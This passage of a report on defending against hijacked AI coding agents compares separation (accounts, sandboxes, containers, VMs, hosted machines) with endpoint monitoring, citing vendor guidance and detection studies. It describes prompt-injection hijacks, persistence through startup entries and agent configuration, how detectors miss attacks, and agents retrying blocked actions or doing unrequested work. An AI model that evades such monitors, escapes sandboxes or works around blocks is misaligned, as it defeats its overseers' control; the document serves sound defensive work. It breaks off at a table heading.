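Microsoft advises keeping OpenClaw off ordinary work computers, even monitored ones, because an agent's access limits what an attacker who takes it over can read, change or steal. If the agent runs somewhere with few files, few credentials and no route to the company's other systems, a successful attack achieves little, even if nobody notices it.

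Training relies on the model to recognise a hostile instruction, and monitoring relies on security software to recognise a harmful change. Separation does not depend on recognising either. If an agent runs under limits that forbid changes to the developer's shell settings, the operating system blocks such a change whether an attacker hijacked the agent, a package contained malicious code or the model made a mistake.

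Separation also helps when monitoring is too slow. If an analyst isolates a laptop ten minutes after an attacker copied a cloud key from it, the attacker still has the key. An attacker can't copy the key from the agent's machine if it was never there. Persistence is also less useful to an attacker when the agent runs in a virtual machine, because a cron entry there starts programs only in that machine, which its owner can delete.

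The protection depends on how strong the boundary is and which programs run inside it. The October 2026 extension ran in the code editor, so a sandbox around the agent's shell commands would not have affected it. If the whole editor had been in a VM, the attacker's key and startup scripts would have ended up there instead of on the laptop. The agent also needs some access to be useful, and Anthropic points out that it can still modify a project folder that its user has made writable, whichever kind of isolation is used.

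### A separate account

When people share a computer, the operating system already normally stops one person's programs from reading another's private files or changing what starts when the other signs in. A company can use the same protection by giving the agent its own account without administrator rights. If an attacker then adds a startup entry or a login key, it belongs to the agent's account and gives no access to the developer's.

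A separate account also makes records clearer, because the operating system logs the agent's actions under a different name from the developer's. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) combines the account with a separate Windows session, which has its own desktop and clipboard. A hijacked agent in that session can't read what the user copies or send false keystrokes to the user's windows.

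OpenAI adopted separate accounts for Codex on Windows after trying to do without them. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen explains that Codex had no sandbox on Windows in September 2025, so users had to either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or let the agent do anything.

The first prototype ran commands under the developer's own account but gave them an extra identity that Windows checked whenever they tried to write. A write succeeded only if both the developer's account and at least one identity on a short list had permission. OpenAI gave the extra identity permission to write in the project folder, except in the subfolders that hold Git's and Codex's settings. This design worked well for files and needed no administrator rights.

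The extra identity did not work well for restricting network access. Windows Firewall can block a user or a program, but it can't single out commands by that identity. Blocking Python would also have blocked the developer's own Python programs. The prototype instead changed settings that common tools use, sending their traffic to a dead address. A malicious program could ignore those settings and connect directly.

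OpenAI therefore had Codex create two local accounts, one for commands that may use the network and one for those that may not. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from the offline account. Creating the accounts and the rule requires administrator rights once, at set-up.

The new accounts couldn't read the developer's files, which would have stopped Codex from doing much of its work, so the set-up program gives them permission to read the developer's profile folder and the main program folders. This design is better at preventing persistence than at hiding secrets. A hijacked command can read many of the developer's files but can't write to most of them, and the firewall stops it from sending out what it reads unless it runs under the online account.

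### An operating-system sandbox

A sandbox can limit a program without giving it a separate user account. macOS includes a sandboxing tool called Seatbelt, and Linux has one called bubblewrap. Before a command starts, the agent program specifies which folders the command may change and whether it may use the network. The operating system enforces those limits while the command runs.

The limits also apply to every program the command starts, including those the agent's own checks miss. For example, an approved test command might start a script, which starts another program, which tries to add a line to .bashrc. The agent program checked only the test command, but the limits still apply to the program that tries to change .bashrc.

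The kernel can check the later steps too, because every program must go through it to open a file. The script and the program it started inherited the sandbox's limits, so the kernel blocks the change to .bashrc no matter how many programs lie between the agent and the attempt. Anthropic gives this as a reason for building Claude Code's sandbox on the operating system's own tools.

Claude Code's sandbox routes its network connections through a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy allows connections to approved domains and prompts the user about new ones. It filters connections by the requested domain name, without decrypting their contents.

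A sandbox of this kind is light enough to start a new one for every command. But the sandboxed program still uses the computer's kernel, so an attacker who knows a serious kernel flaw might be able to take over the whole computer.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container packages a program with the files and tools it needs, and gives the program a separate view of the disk and of running processes. The program can't see the developer's home folder unless someone shares it. Developers usually share only the project folder, so an agent in the container can edit the code but can't see the SSH keys or browser data stored elsewhere.

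Many programmers already use dev containers, which an editor such as VS Code manages. The project includes the container's description, so everyone on a team can work in the same environment. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish examples with a firewall that blocks connections to unlisted addresses. According to *Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI's example keeps Codex's configuration and command history in storage that outlasts the container. This saves developers from setting up Codex again, but a malicious change to the configuration could outlast the container too.

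Containers normally share the host's kernel, as sandboxes do, but a virtual machine (VM) has its own. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the VM's kernel gains control of the VM but needs another flaw, in the software that runs the VM, to reach the laptop. NVIDIA therefore recommends running agents in a VM or an equivalent. It considers gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a container and the host's kernel, better than sharing the kernel directly but possibly weaker than a VM.

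VMs use more memory and take longer to start than containers, though NVIDIA says the extra time is often modest compared with waiting for the model. A microVM uses less memory and starts faster than a full VM because it leaves out most of what a full simulated computer contains. Docker offers microVMs for coding agents, and Microsoft said in June 2026 that it planned to add them to Windows for riskier work, such as running untrusted code. One reason it gave was that models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

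### A separate or hosted machine

A separate physical computer shares neither a kernel nor a disk with the user's laptop. An attacker who takes it over has to reach the laptop some other way, such as through the office network, an account that both machines use or a file that someone copies across. The company has to buy and maintain another computer, but a small one is often enough because the model usually runs in the vendor's cloud.

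The agent's provider can also supply the machine. In a Claude Code cloud session, commands run in a VM that Anthropic manages, and a proxy limits which sites the VM can contact. A second proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the VM and gives the session narrower credentials for the project. A hijacked agent can use the access it has, but it can't copy the user's token from the VM's disk.

Codex's cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages, and it works in two phases. During set-up, the container can use the network to install the project's packages, and can use any secrets the user configured. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work offline unless the user has enabled internet access. By the time the agent reads a hostile instruction, it should have no stored secrets to steal and no direct way to send data out. A malicious package could still run during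 set-up, when the secrets and the network are both available.

Microsoft sells hosted Windows computers for agents through Windows 365 for Agents, which became generally available in June 2026. An agent takes a computer from a pool, does its task and returns the computer, which the service then resets (Marcussen, *Windows 365 for Agents*, 2026). Microsoft describes each computer as disposable. In all three services, commands never run on the user's laptop, though files the agent produces may end up there.

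### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

A company can configure any of these arrangements too loosely. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks NVIDIA's own systems to find weaknesses, considers three limits mandatory for coding agents. Each blocks a different part of an attacker's attempt to keep access.

The first is a limit on outgoing connections. Processes in the sandbox may contact only approved addresses, and connecting to any other address needs the user's consent. In NVIDIA's 2025 demonstration, the installation script could still have run under this limit, but it couldn't have connected to the attacker's server unless someone had approved that address. NVIDIA also wants name lookups to go only to trusted servers, because an attacker can hide stolen data in the names a computer looks up.

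This limit isn't enough by itself because it covers only programs inside the sandbox. If a hijacked agent adds a line to the user's shell settings, that line runs the next time the user opens a terminal, outside the sandbox and with normal network access. NVIDIA therefore also blocks the agent from writing outside its working folder, apart from the exceptions in its tiers. This protects shell settings, LaunchAgents, the Startup folder and the list of authorised SSH keys. It also stops an attacker from putting a fake copy of Python on the search path or editing Git's personal settings to redirect traffic.

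The working folder has to stay writable, and it often contains hooks, tool-server settings and instruction files. Mini Shai-Hulud used such files in project folders to restart itself. NVIDIA's remaining mandatory control therefore bars agents from editing their own configuration, even inside the project. Many agents run hooks and start tool servers outside the sandbox, so a sandboxed agent could add a hook that later runs unconfined. Anthropic warns of the same risk with the settings files that Claude Code loads.

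These controls prevent the agent from creating a malicious hook, but a downloaded project may already contain one. NVIDIA therefore recommends putting the whole editor inside the sandbox, along with every hook, skill and tool server it starts, and running them under their own account where possible.

Credentials need separate treatment because programs in a sandbox often inherit all of those in the developer's environment. NVIDIA suggests starting the sandbox with none and supplying only those the task requires. Ideally, a separate program issues short-lived tokens. An attacker who copied one would have to use it quickly and couldn't use it for anything outside the task.

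NVIDIA bases this advice on its red team's experience and doesn't report how many attacks the controls stopped in tests. The reasoning is still strong, because each control addresses a method that attackers have used. Other organisations have begun to pass the advice on, including Dartmouth, whose *Securing Agentic Workflows*, published for developer teams in May 2026, presents the three controls as non-negotiable.

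### Microsoft's advice on OpenClaw

In February 2026, Microsoft recommended running OpenClaw on a dedicated VM or a separate computer. Microsoft expects that an agent browsing the web and installing extensions will eventually process malicious input, so it prioritizes containment and recovery over prevention alone.

Microsoft also recommends that the company give the agent its own low-privilege accounts and tokens and replace those credentials regularly. It advises giving the agent access only to data that isn't sensitive and limiting the machine's outgoing connections to the destinations the work requires.

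Separate credentials matter as much as a separate machine. In Microsoft's poisoned-skill scenario, the attacker acts with the agent's stolen tokens. If those tokens open an employee's main mailbox, the attacker can read it even if OpenClaw runs on a separate computer. Tokens for a mailbox created for the agent would expose only what people have sent there.

Backups need similar care. OpenClaw's workspace folder contains the agent's working state without its credentials, while the folder above it contains both. Backing up the larger folder makes recovery easier, but anyone who steals the backup also gets the credentials. Restoring it may also bring back credentials that the attacker already has.

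Microsoft has a commercial interest here, since it sells monitoring software and hosted computers for agents. But it also said that not deploying OpenClaw may be the right decision for most environments, advice that promotes neither product. By June, Microsoft was more positive about running the agent on Windows, and announced that two of OpenClaw's main components could run inside Microsoft Execution Containers, a new system for confining agents. The first preview offered separate Windows sessions and limits on processes, both weaker than the dedicated VM Microsoft had recommended in February.

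### What six government agencies recommend

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Until standards mature, they say, organisations should prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

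The agencies recommend dividing systems so that one failing agent can't affect the others, putting high-risk agents in separate areas, and denying agents write access to logs. The guidance gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write almost anywhere on the company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. Without write access to the logs, it could have installed the patch but not destroyed the evidence. The agencies also want a person to review any request to delete logs before it takes effect.

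An agent should have only the access its task requires and lose any extra rights as soon as it no longer needs them. The agencies prefer credentials that expire when a job ends, and they want each agent to have its own identity. They also tell organisations not to let agents change their own privileges.

This guidance is deliberately general. It covers agents that approve purchases or answer customers as well as agents that write code. An appendix calls for a "secure, sandboxed environment", but the guidance doesn't specify what kind, compare accounts, containers and VMs, or prescribe a separate computer. A company could probably follow it with a well-restricted account on a developer's laptop. The guidance is good evidence that governments agree on the principle of separation, but it gives little help in deciding how much separation to use.

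### What the products isolate by default

Most users keep a product's default settings, so vendors' defaults probably affect more people than any published guidance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft document very different defaults.

| Product | Isolation by default | Main limits when isolation is on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's computer | None; the user can turn on a sandbox | Shell commands write only in the working folder and contact only approved domains |
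| Claude Code in the cloud | VM managed by Anthropic | Approved sites only; original GitHub token stays outside |
| Codex on the user's computer | Operating-system sandbox | Commands write only in the workspace and temporary folders, with no network access |
| Codex in the cloud | Container managed by OpenAI | Agent works offline, without the set-up secrets |
| Windows agent workspace (preview) | Off; an administrator can turn it on | Separate account and session, with access to six of the user's folders |

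#### Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the built-in file-editing tools, tool servers or hooks. Sandboxed commands can still read most of the computer unless the user restricts this. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the sandbox can't start, for instance because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without it. A company can configure Claude Code to stop instead, and can also prevent it from asking to rerun blocked commands outside the sandbox.

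Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a broader tool offered in preview, encloses the whole of Claude Code and blocks writes to several dangerous places, including the project's tool-server settings and Git hooks. Users still have to give Claude Code access to its own settings folder but deny access to the files there that could start something in a later session. Neither tool fully solves the problem for a company with many Windows laptops. The built-in sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows, so Anthropic recommends Windows' Linux subsystem, a container or a VM.

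#### Codex

Codex starts with more protection. If Git or a similar tool tracks changes in a folder, the recommended setting lets the agent edit files there without asking, but requires approval to use the network or edit anything elsewhere. For other folders, Codex recommends read-only access. By default, Codex also protects the project's Git folder and two folders for agent settings, which implements part of NVIDIA's rule on configuration.

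The planted file in the Downloads-folder case contained instructions for Codex to change settings stored outside that folder. Under these defaults, that change should have required approval from the user or from the model that reviews such requests. The protection therefore depends on people keeping the defaults and on the user or model judging requests well. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes three built-in profiles, one of which removes all local restrictions.

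OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends stronger separation to developers who build their own agent applications. It advises them to run the work in isolated machines such as VMs, and to use separate ones for users who mustn't share data. An escape could do more damage in an application that serves many customers than on one developer's laptop, which may explain the difference. But a laptop full of company credentials is also a valuable target.

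#### Windows

Microsoft's agent workspace gives each agent its own desktop and a standard account without administrator rights. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) commits the company to defending the workspace as a security boundary, so researchers who find a way out can expect Microsoft to treat the flaw as a vulnerability.

The feature was still an experimental preview in December 2025, and it works only with agents designed for it, such as Microsoft's Copilot Actions. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists six folders an agent can request: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The user's Startup folder isn't in any of them, so the boundary protects it, but many people keep almost all their work in Documents and on the desktop. Newer preview versions ask the user before an agent opens these folders and allow a different rule for each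 agent.

Execution Containers became generally available in October 2026 and are meant for a wider range of agents. A developer or administrator lists the files and network destinations an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list. In the example in Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a coding agent can edit a website's code but only read the live server's configuration. The agent can't edit the list, so a hijacked model can't give itself more access.

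An agent gets this protection only if its developer has adopted the system, as GitHub has for Copilot CLI. Companies also need a way to enforce the limits across all their laptops. In October, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that Microsoft would "soon" add such controls to Intune, its device-management service.

### What separation costs

The most obvious drawback of separation is the work of setting it up. OpenAI's Windows design needed two new accounts, firewall rules, changes to folder permissions and separate programs to manage them, and changing the permissions can take a long time in a large project. Codex does most of this automatically, but users of Anthropic's sandbox runtime have to list the permitted folders and domains themselves and may need several attempts before everything works.

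Missing files and tools are a harder problem. OpenAI considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable VM included with some editions of Windows, and Wiesen agrees that its boundary is much stronger. OpenAI rejected it because Codex has to work directly with the developer's project and tools, and because the Home edition of Windows doesn't include it. OpenAI also rejected AppContainer, a sandbox built into Windows, because it suits apps whose needs are known in advance. A coding agent may need a compiler, a package manager and a database, and nobody can list everything it will need beforehand.

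Even a light sandbox breaks some common tools. Docker, which many developers use to run containers, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests running Docker commands outside it. Each exception makes the agent more useful but also gives an attacker another way to act without the sandbox's limits.

Hosted machines have the same trade-off on a larger scale. Many companies keep old business software and shared files on their own networks, and Marcussen says Windows 365 for Agents couldn't reach them until Microsoft announced a preview feature in November 2026. The feature removes a serious obstacle to using hosted agents, but it also gives a hijacked agent a route into the company's internal systems.

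Separation can make work more convenient because a user has less reason to approve each command when the agent can't reach anything important. Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking, and requests approval only when a command needs to go outside the sandbox. Codex works in much the same way. Installing a new package still causes an interruption if network access is off, so a developer who installs packages often may be tempted to leave it on.

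## Can monitoring tell a hijacked agent from a working one?

Many developers will keep running agents on their ordinary laptops, where endpoint monitoring has to catch any attack the model doesn't stop. The monitoring software can record almost everything an agent does there, but the record helps only if someone can spot the attack in it. That depends on whether an attacker's actions differ from what agents normally do.

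Security software often looks for departures from a program's usual behaviour. A spreadsheet program that opens a command shell is suspicious because spreadsheet programs rarely need one. Hernández and Lo Prete argue that this approach works poorly for agents, because an agent's behaviour changes with its prompt. In their view, an agent resembles a person at the keyboard more than an ordinary program. It might set up a database in the morning and delete a hundred files in the afternoon because its user asked for both.

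### A week of alerts at Sophos

Sophos examined which of its Windows detection rules AI agents triggered during seven days in June 2026. It counted unique machines instead of events, so one busy laptop couldn't dominate the results. Some rules block an action, while others silently record it.

Credential access (reading stored passwords and keys) made up 56.2% of the hits on blocking rules, and execution (running code in ways that attackers favour) made up 28.8%. On the silent rules, by contrast, 38.5% of hits were for evading detection and 34.0% were for command and control, the traffic between a compromised computer and its attacker. Sophos attributes this to agents making network calls, starting other programs and writing commands that resemble an attacker's.

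The credential rule that fires most often blocks programs that decrypt the logins saved in a browser. Under Claude Code, a browser-control skill from GStack, a popular skill package, used PowerShell to decrypt saved browser data. Sophos thinks the activity was almost certainly harmless but that the rule was still right to fire. In another case, Claude Code closed the running browser and started a Python script that opened the browser's stored credentials. It also listed the logins in the Windows credential store, which Sophos thought suspicious enough on its own to bring in an analyst.

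Codex tried to download Python from the official Python website with a built-in Windows tool that attackers often use for downloads, and Sophos blocked it. Codex tried several variations over the next ten minutes and then switched to a different tool, which Sophos also blocked. Sophos used to regard this kind of switching as a sign of a human intruder, because a simple script would have given up.

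Cursor's blocked write to the Startup folder falls under persistence, though its purpose remained unclear. Sophos gives no figure for persistence, but it must have accounted for less than the third-largest category, which had only 4.1% of the blocking hits.

These percentages are shares of alerts, so the 56.2% doesn't mean that over half of agents went looking for passwords. Calculating how often agents misbehave would require the number of machines on which agents ran without setting off any rule, which Sophos didn't publish. The shares also depend on which rules Sophos has written. The data cover only one week of one vendor's Windows customers, which Sophos acknowledges is a small base, and The Hacker News calls the data "not an industry census". The examples do show that agents doing ordinary work set off rules designed to catch intruders.

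### The tunnels on a developer's Mac

A case from July 2026 shows that even specialists can find a single set of alerts hard to interpret. The security company Elastic was investigating a developer's Mac where its software had been flagging VPN and tunnelling programs since 20 July. On 23 July, Claude Code was running on the Mac in a mode that skips permission prompts. A shell it had started kept requesting a login page at a public web address until the page responded. The shell then sent a username and password and retrieved a spending summary.

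The address belonged to a free tunnel service, which gives a program on a laptop a public web address so that people elsewhere can reach it without changing the firewall. The Claude Code session opened another tunnel through Cloudflare, and Elastic's software flagged a third tunnelling program the same day. The session also installed LaunchAgents to keep the tunnels running. One LaunchAgent ran a check every 60 seconds.

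An attacker might do all of this, and the October 2026 extension also used a LaunchAgent to keep a tunnel open. But the developer may have asked Claude Code to make a private dashboard available from outside the office. The session retrieved data about spending and advertisements, and the LaunchAgents had matching names for a server, its tunnels and a watchdog. The commands on this Mac contained the Russian word for "check", which an analyst might take as a clue to a foreign intruder, but a Russian-speaking developer would use the same word.

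Elastic did not choose between the two explanations, and it advises analysts to record both when the evidence supports both. It did not publish the developer's request to Claude Code or an explanation from the developer, either of which would probably have settled the question. The alerts were useful even if no attacker was involved, because the tunnels could expose an internal application to the internet and the password was visible in the recorded commands.

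No single alert rule covered the whole sequence in this case. On 22 July, Elastic's software had recorded a jump in the number of programs that agents were starting, but much of that activity comes from routine tools. The analysts reconstructed the events from the poor reputation of a web address and a group of alerts, including one from a rule called "Persistence via GenAI Tool".

### Why false alarms outnumber real ones

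A detection rule can be quite accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because hijacked agents are rare. Suppose a company runs agents on 2,000 machines, and attackers hijack the agents on two of them in one week. A rule that catches 90% of hijacks and also fires on 2% of the other machines would produce, on average, 1.8 true alerts and about 40 false ones that week, so only about one alert in 23 would be real.

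Now suppose the company uses a narrower rule that fires on 0.1% of the unaffected machines. If it still catches 90% of hijacks, it produces the same 1.8 true alerts but only about two false ones. In general, if $h$ is the share of machines with a hijacked agent, $t$ the share of hijacks that the rule catches and $f$ the share of other machines on which it fires, then the share of alerts that are real is

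$$\frac{ht}{ht+(1-h)f}$$

When $h$ is tiny, $f$ matters far more than $t$. The table shows what happens if the narrower rule also misses more attacks.

| Invented rule | Hijacks caught | Other machines flagged | True alerts a week | False alerts a week | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 90% | 2% | 1.8 | 40 | 4% |
| Narrow | 90% | 0.1% | 1.8 | 2 | 47% |
| Narrow, less sensitive | 60% | 0.1% | 1.2 | 2 | 38% |

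If an analyst needs half an hour for each alert, false alarms take up 20 hours a week under the broad rule and one hour under the narrow rule. Most companies would probably also have far fewer than two hijacks a week. With one a year, the broad rule would produce about 2,080 false alarms for each hijack, and the narrow rule about 104.

False alarms don't occur at random, although the calculation treats them as if they did. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) traces them to legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups, emergency repairs and newly built programs. The same few teams will therefore set off the same rule week after week. This makes tuning easier, because one well-chosen exception can remove many alerts. The danger is that analysts get used to dismissing alerts from the machines where agents do the most unusual work.

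### Is persistence a better signal?

Agents open shells, download files and contact servers in almost every session, so rules that flag those actions will have a high $f$. But few programming tasks require a program that starts at every sign-in, and Sophos regards a write to the Startup folder as unexpected behaviour for a coding agent.

A lasting change also gives analysts more time to investigate. A new LaunchAgent stays on the disk, where an analyst can read it the next day and ask the developer about it, whereas the only trace of a stolen cloud key may be one file read among thousands. But a company that watches only for persistence will miss an attacker who takes the key and never returns.

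Neither Sophos nor Elastic has published how often harmless agents create startup entries, so $f$ for a persistence rule is uncertain. Both found cases that might have been harmless. The 0.1% in the invented example is a target for such a rule, not a measurement.

The argument is much weaker for the agent's own files. Agents change their memory, instructions and settings as part of normal work, so a change there is poor evidence of an attack. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) ran 55 attacks on such files and 60 harmless sessions of coding, research, system administration and general assistance, using a simplified version of OpenClaw on Linux. The agent updated its own files in 32 of the harmless sessions. Several of the detectors use system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel, such as a request to open a file.

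| Detector | What sets it off | Attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | A change to a monitored file | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Fixed rules about system activity | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | An unfamiliar sequence of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| Decision tree | The size, timing and similar features of a write | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE caught nearly every attack, but it flagged every harmless session in which the agent updated its files. STIDE flagged almost everything. The decision tree raised few false alarms, but it could judge only 23 of the attacks and missed eight of those. If each machine ran one session a week, Falco's false-alarm rate of 21 in 60 would give the invented company about 700 false alarms a week. Real rates may well be lower, because Chen and colleagues chose tasks to exercise different kinds of file updates and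 did not sample ordinary users.

Better records of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Chen and colleagues could identify which program had changed which file in all 21 attacks they examined for this purpose, and in all 21 matching harmless sessions. As with the behavioural twins that Canale and Soulis describe, a detector given only the program, the file and the type of operation can't distinguish an attacker's edit from a wanted one.

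One way to narrow the rule is to check which program made the change. Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* raises an alert when a program that doesn't normally edit an agent's settings does so. Like Sysdig's similar rule, it is better suited to detecting outside malware than a hijacked agent that edits its own settings.

### Exempting agents or keeping the alerts

The Hacker News suggests that a company flooded with alerts exempt its approved agents only from noisy execution rules. The company could exempt actions that start from a known agent, happen in its working or temporary folder, or download from a reputable site. That last exemption would have let Codex fetch Python. Sophos has already made a similar change to a rule more than five years old. The rule looked for an odd way of formatting PowerShell commands that agents now use too.

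A hijacked agent is still the approved agent, with the same name, publisher's signature and working folder, so an exemption for the agent also covers whoever has taken it over. If Sophos had exempted everything that Cursor starts, or every script in a temporary folder, it would not have blocked the write to the Startup folder. An exemption for Cursor could also have hidden the October 2026 extension, which ran inside the editor.

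Exemptions therefore need to apply to particular rules, not to an agent as a whole. The Hacker News would exclude credentials from any exemption, since an agent shouldn't be able to decrypt them just because its user could. Elastic would also exclude persistence and tunnels, and advises against automatically closing alerts about any of these just because Claude or Cursor appears among the parent processes. It treats the number of programs an agent starts as background, useful mainly for working out the order of events.

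Elastic also has a rule that flags endpoint alerts on any program started, directly or indirectly, by an AI tool, rather than exempting agents. This seems a sensible way to direct analysts to agents, provided that few of the underlying alerts are false alarms.

Keeping persistence alerts prominent causes little disruption where agents seldom create startup entries. The alerts will irritate some developers, particularly those who build background services. A company could let developers record expected changes in advance, but it would then need to prevent the agent from writing those records.

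### Joining the agent's messages to its actions

In both the Sophos and Elastic cases, the analysts could see what the agent did but not what its user had asked for. An agent's own log often includes the request but can miss what the agent's commands do. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a script that reads the user's SSH keys and uploads them. The agent's log shows only one command, without the files the script read or the server it contacted. A full account therefore needs both the agent's log and the system's records.

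*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) monitors both an agent's messages and its system activity on Linux. It captures messages to and from the model at the point where the agent program encrypts or decrypts them. It also records new processes, opened files and network connections from within the kernel. To match an action to a message, it checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the model's reply, and whether names or addresses in the reply reappear in the action. A separate model then analyzes the combined record for suspicious behavior.

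The researchers tested AgentSight on an agent asked to download and build a C program. The project's documentation led to a web page with a hidden instruction, which made the agent send an outside server a system file listing the computer's accounts. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. The tool slowed three ordinary programming jobs by an average of 2.9%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one staged attack, and Zheng and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written, so the attacker can try to mislead it.

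AgentSight's short time window doesn't suit a startup entry that runs hours later. *Agent-Warden*, by Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), can follow such delayed actions because it labels processes and files, much as Bao and colleagues' AgentLoupe does. In the test, a script started by the agent wrote a file, another command renamed it, and an independent program on the computer then read it. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions reconstructed this chain in all 30 runs on each of two types of processor. Agent-Warden slowed the work by 0.2% to 3.5%.

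An analyst could use such a chain to trace a suspicious script back to an agent's session. But the labels disappear when the computer restarts, which is when many startup entries first run, so a company would have to store them permanently to investigate those cases. Unlike AgentLoupe, Agent-Warden ignores the agent's messages, so it can show where a script came from but not whether the user wanted it.

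#### How much the combination helps

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, provide the broadest comparison. They recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Code in containers, some with attacks and some without, and kept both the agent's side (its transcript and tool descriptions) and its system calls. They gave ten detectors the agent's side, the system calls, or both. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random attack session above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives the ten detectors' average scores for three of the twelve types of attack.

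| Type of attack | Agent's side only | System calls only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence in several stages | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.982 |
| Leaking secrets through a log file | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Planting a reference in text the agent looks up | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |

Transcripts and system calls can each reveal attacks that the other misses. A secret that a tool quietly copies to a log never appears in the transcript, while a misleading reference leaves little trace in the system calls. Using both greatly improves detection of persistence, although that result rests on only 24 attack sessions. When King and colleagues tested the detectors on attack families absent from their training, seven of the ten still did best with both kinds of evidence, but the highest score, 0.922, came from a model that used system calls alone.

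These results partly answer Hernández and Lo Prete's worry that agents have no normal behaviour. The typical attack session looked like the typical harmless one on the most important measurements, and the detectors had to rely on the more extreme sessions. Falco's default rules, written for servers, scored 0.565 to 0.572, barely above guessing, while detectors trained on agents did far better. But ranking sessions well doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm rate, and the test didn't cover agents built into code editors or started directly on a shared computer, both common setups for developers.

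#### Comparing actions with the request

Argus, described in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026), uses the user's request to block an agent's actions as well as explain them. It is designed to accept only text that the user typed or supplied at launch, so that a web page can't grant permissions. It works out from that text which files and servers the task involves. The agent can work freely in its project folder, but if it tries to change a file elsewhere or send data to an unlisted server, Argus pauses the action and checks it against the request, using a separate model for unclear cases. Argus stops only the offending command, so the agent can look for another way to finish the task.

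This approach could have resolved the question about Cursor and the Startup folder, because a user who wanted the program to open at sign-in would presumably have asked for it. In 126 attack runs and 43 harmless ones, Argus stopped an average of 74.1% of attacks, ranging from 61.1% to 100% across four models. The agents kept 96.8% to 98.4% of their usefulness on the tasks. Argus would probably miss a hook added to the project folder, since the agent is allowed to change any file there.

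Agents can also depart from a request without being hijacked. Among tasks that an agent completed successfully in all three attempts, Bühler and colleagues found activity unrelated to the task in 18% of cases. Conversely, an attack can occur within a task the owner requested. In Maloyan and Namiot's health-check example, the owner asked for the scheduled job, and only the address in it came from the attacker.

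Another option is to search the agent's incoming text for hostile instructions. Microsoft has made Defender's version generally available on Windows and extended it to OpenClaw and the ChatGPT desktop program. Its alerts include details of the agent and the session, which would spare an analyst much of the reconstruction that Elastic had to do. The risk of false alarms depends heavily on the detector. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested several, though not Microsoft's, on harmless results from agents' tools. One flagged none of the results in a standard benchmark. Another flagged 30.1% and would have interrupted 69.1% of the tasks, even though it flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages. A company therefore can't rely on a false-alarm rate that a vendor measured on ordinary text.

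Most of these tests are too small to show that a detector would raise few enough false alarms for the invented company. Bühler and colleagues' fixed rules caught four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 harmless runs. But rules with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising none in 50 independent runs. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would need about 3,000 harmless runs without a false alarm.

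## How much separation is enough?

Developers of coding agents have mostly settled for a separate account or an operating-system sandbox. OpenAI chose separate accounts for Codex on Windows, and Anthropic offers an optional sandbox for Claude Code. Neither company claims its approach is enough for every purpose.

Others recommend more separation, at least for OpenClaw. Microsoft recommended a dedicated VM or a separate computer. VentureBeat prefers a VM that lasts only as long as the task, and describes how to run OpenClaw in one for about $7 to $10 a month with Moltworker, an open-source framework from the network company Cloudflare. VentureBeat considers this safer than the $599 Mac mini that set-up guides suggest, because the Mac has full network access and keeps the agent's credentials in plain text.

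NVIDIA takes a middle position. It treats limits enforced by the operating system as mandatory, but only recommends a VM. It acknowledges that the mandatory limits leave gaps, including hooks that arrive with a project, kernel flaws and secrets within the agent's reach. A VM closes the kernel gap, and also contains the hooks if the whole editor runs inside it. It doesn't protect secrets that the user puts in the VM.

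The two sides are partly talking about different agents. An assistant that handles its owner's email all day reads far more text from strangers than a coding agent working on a company's private project does.

### Two attacks in five setups

The October 2026 extension and the Mini Shai-Hulud worm make a good comparison because researchers have analysed the code of both. The tables below cover each attack in five setups. R marks what researchers or Cursor reported about the code, and I marks an inference from that code and from how accounts and VMs work. Nobody has published a test of either attack in all five setups.

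The comparison assumes that the editor, the agent and any package installation all run inside the setup being compared. The VM has the developer's usual GitHub login, while the separate machine has its own accounts, which can access only a few repositories. The last column lists what remains after the user removes the malicious extension or package and, for the VM setup, deletes the VM.

**The October 2026 extension**

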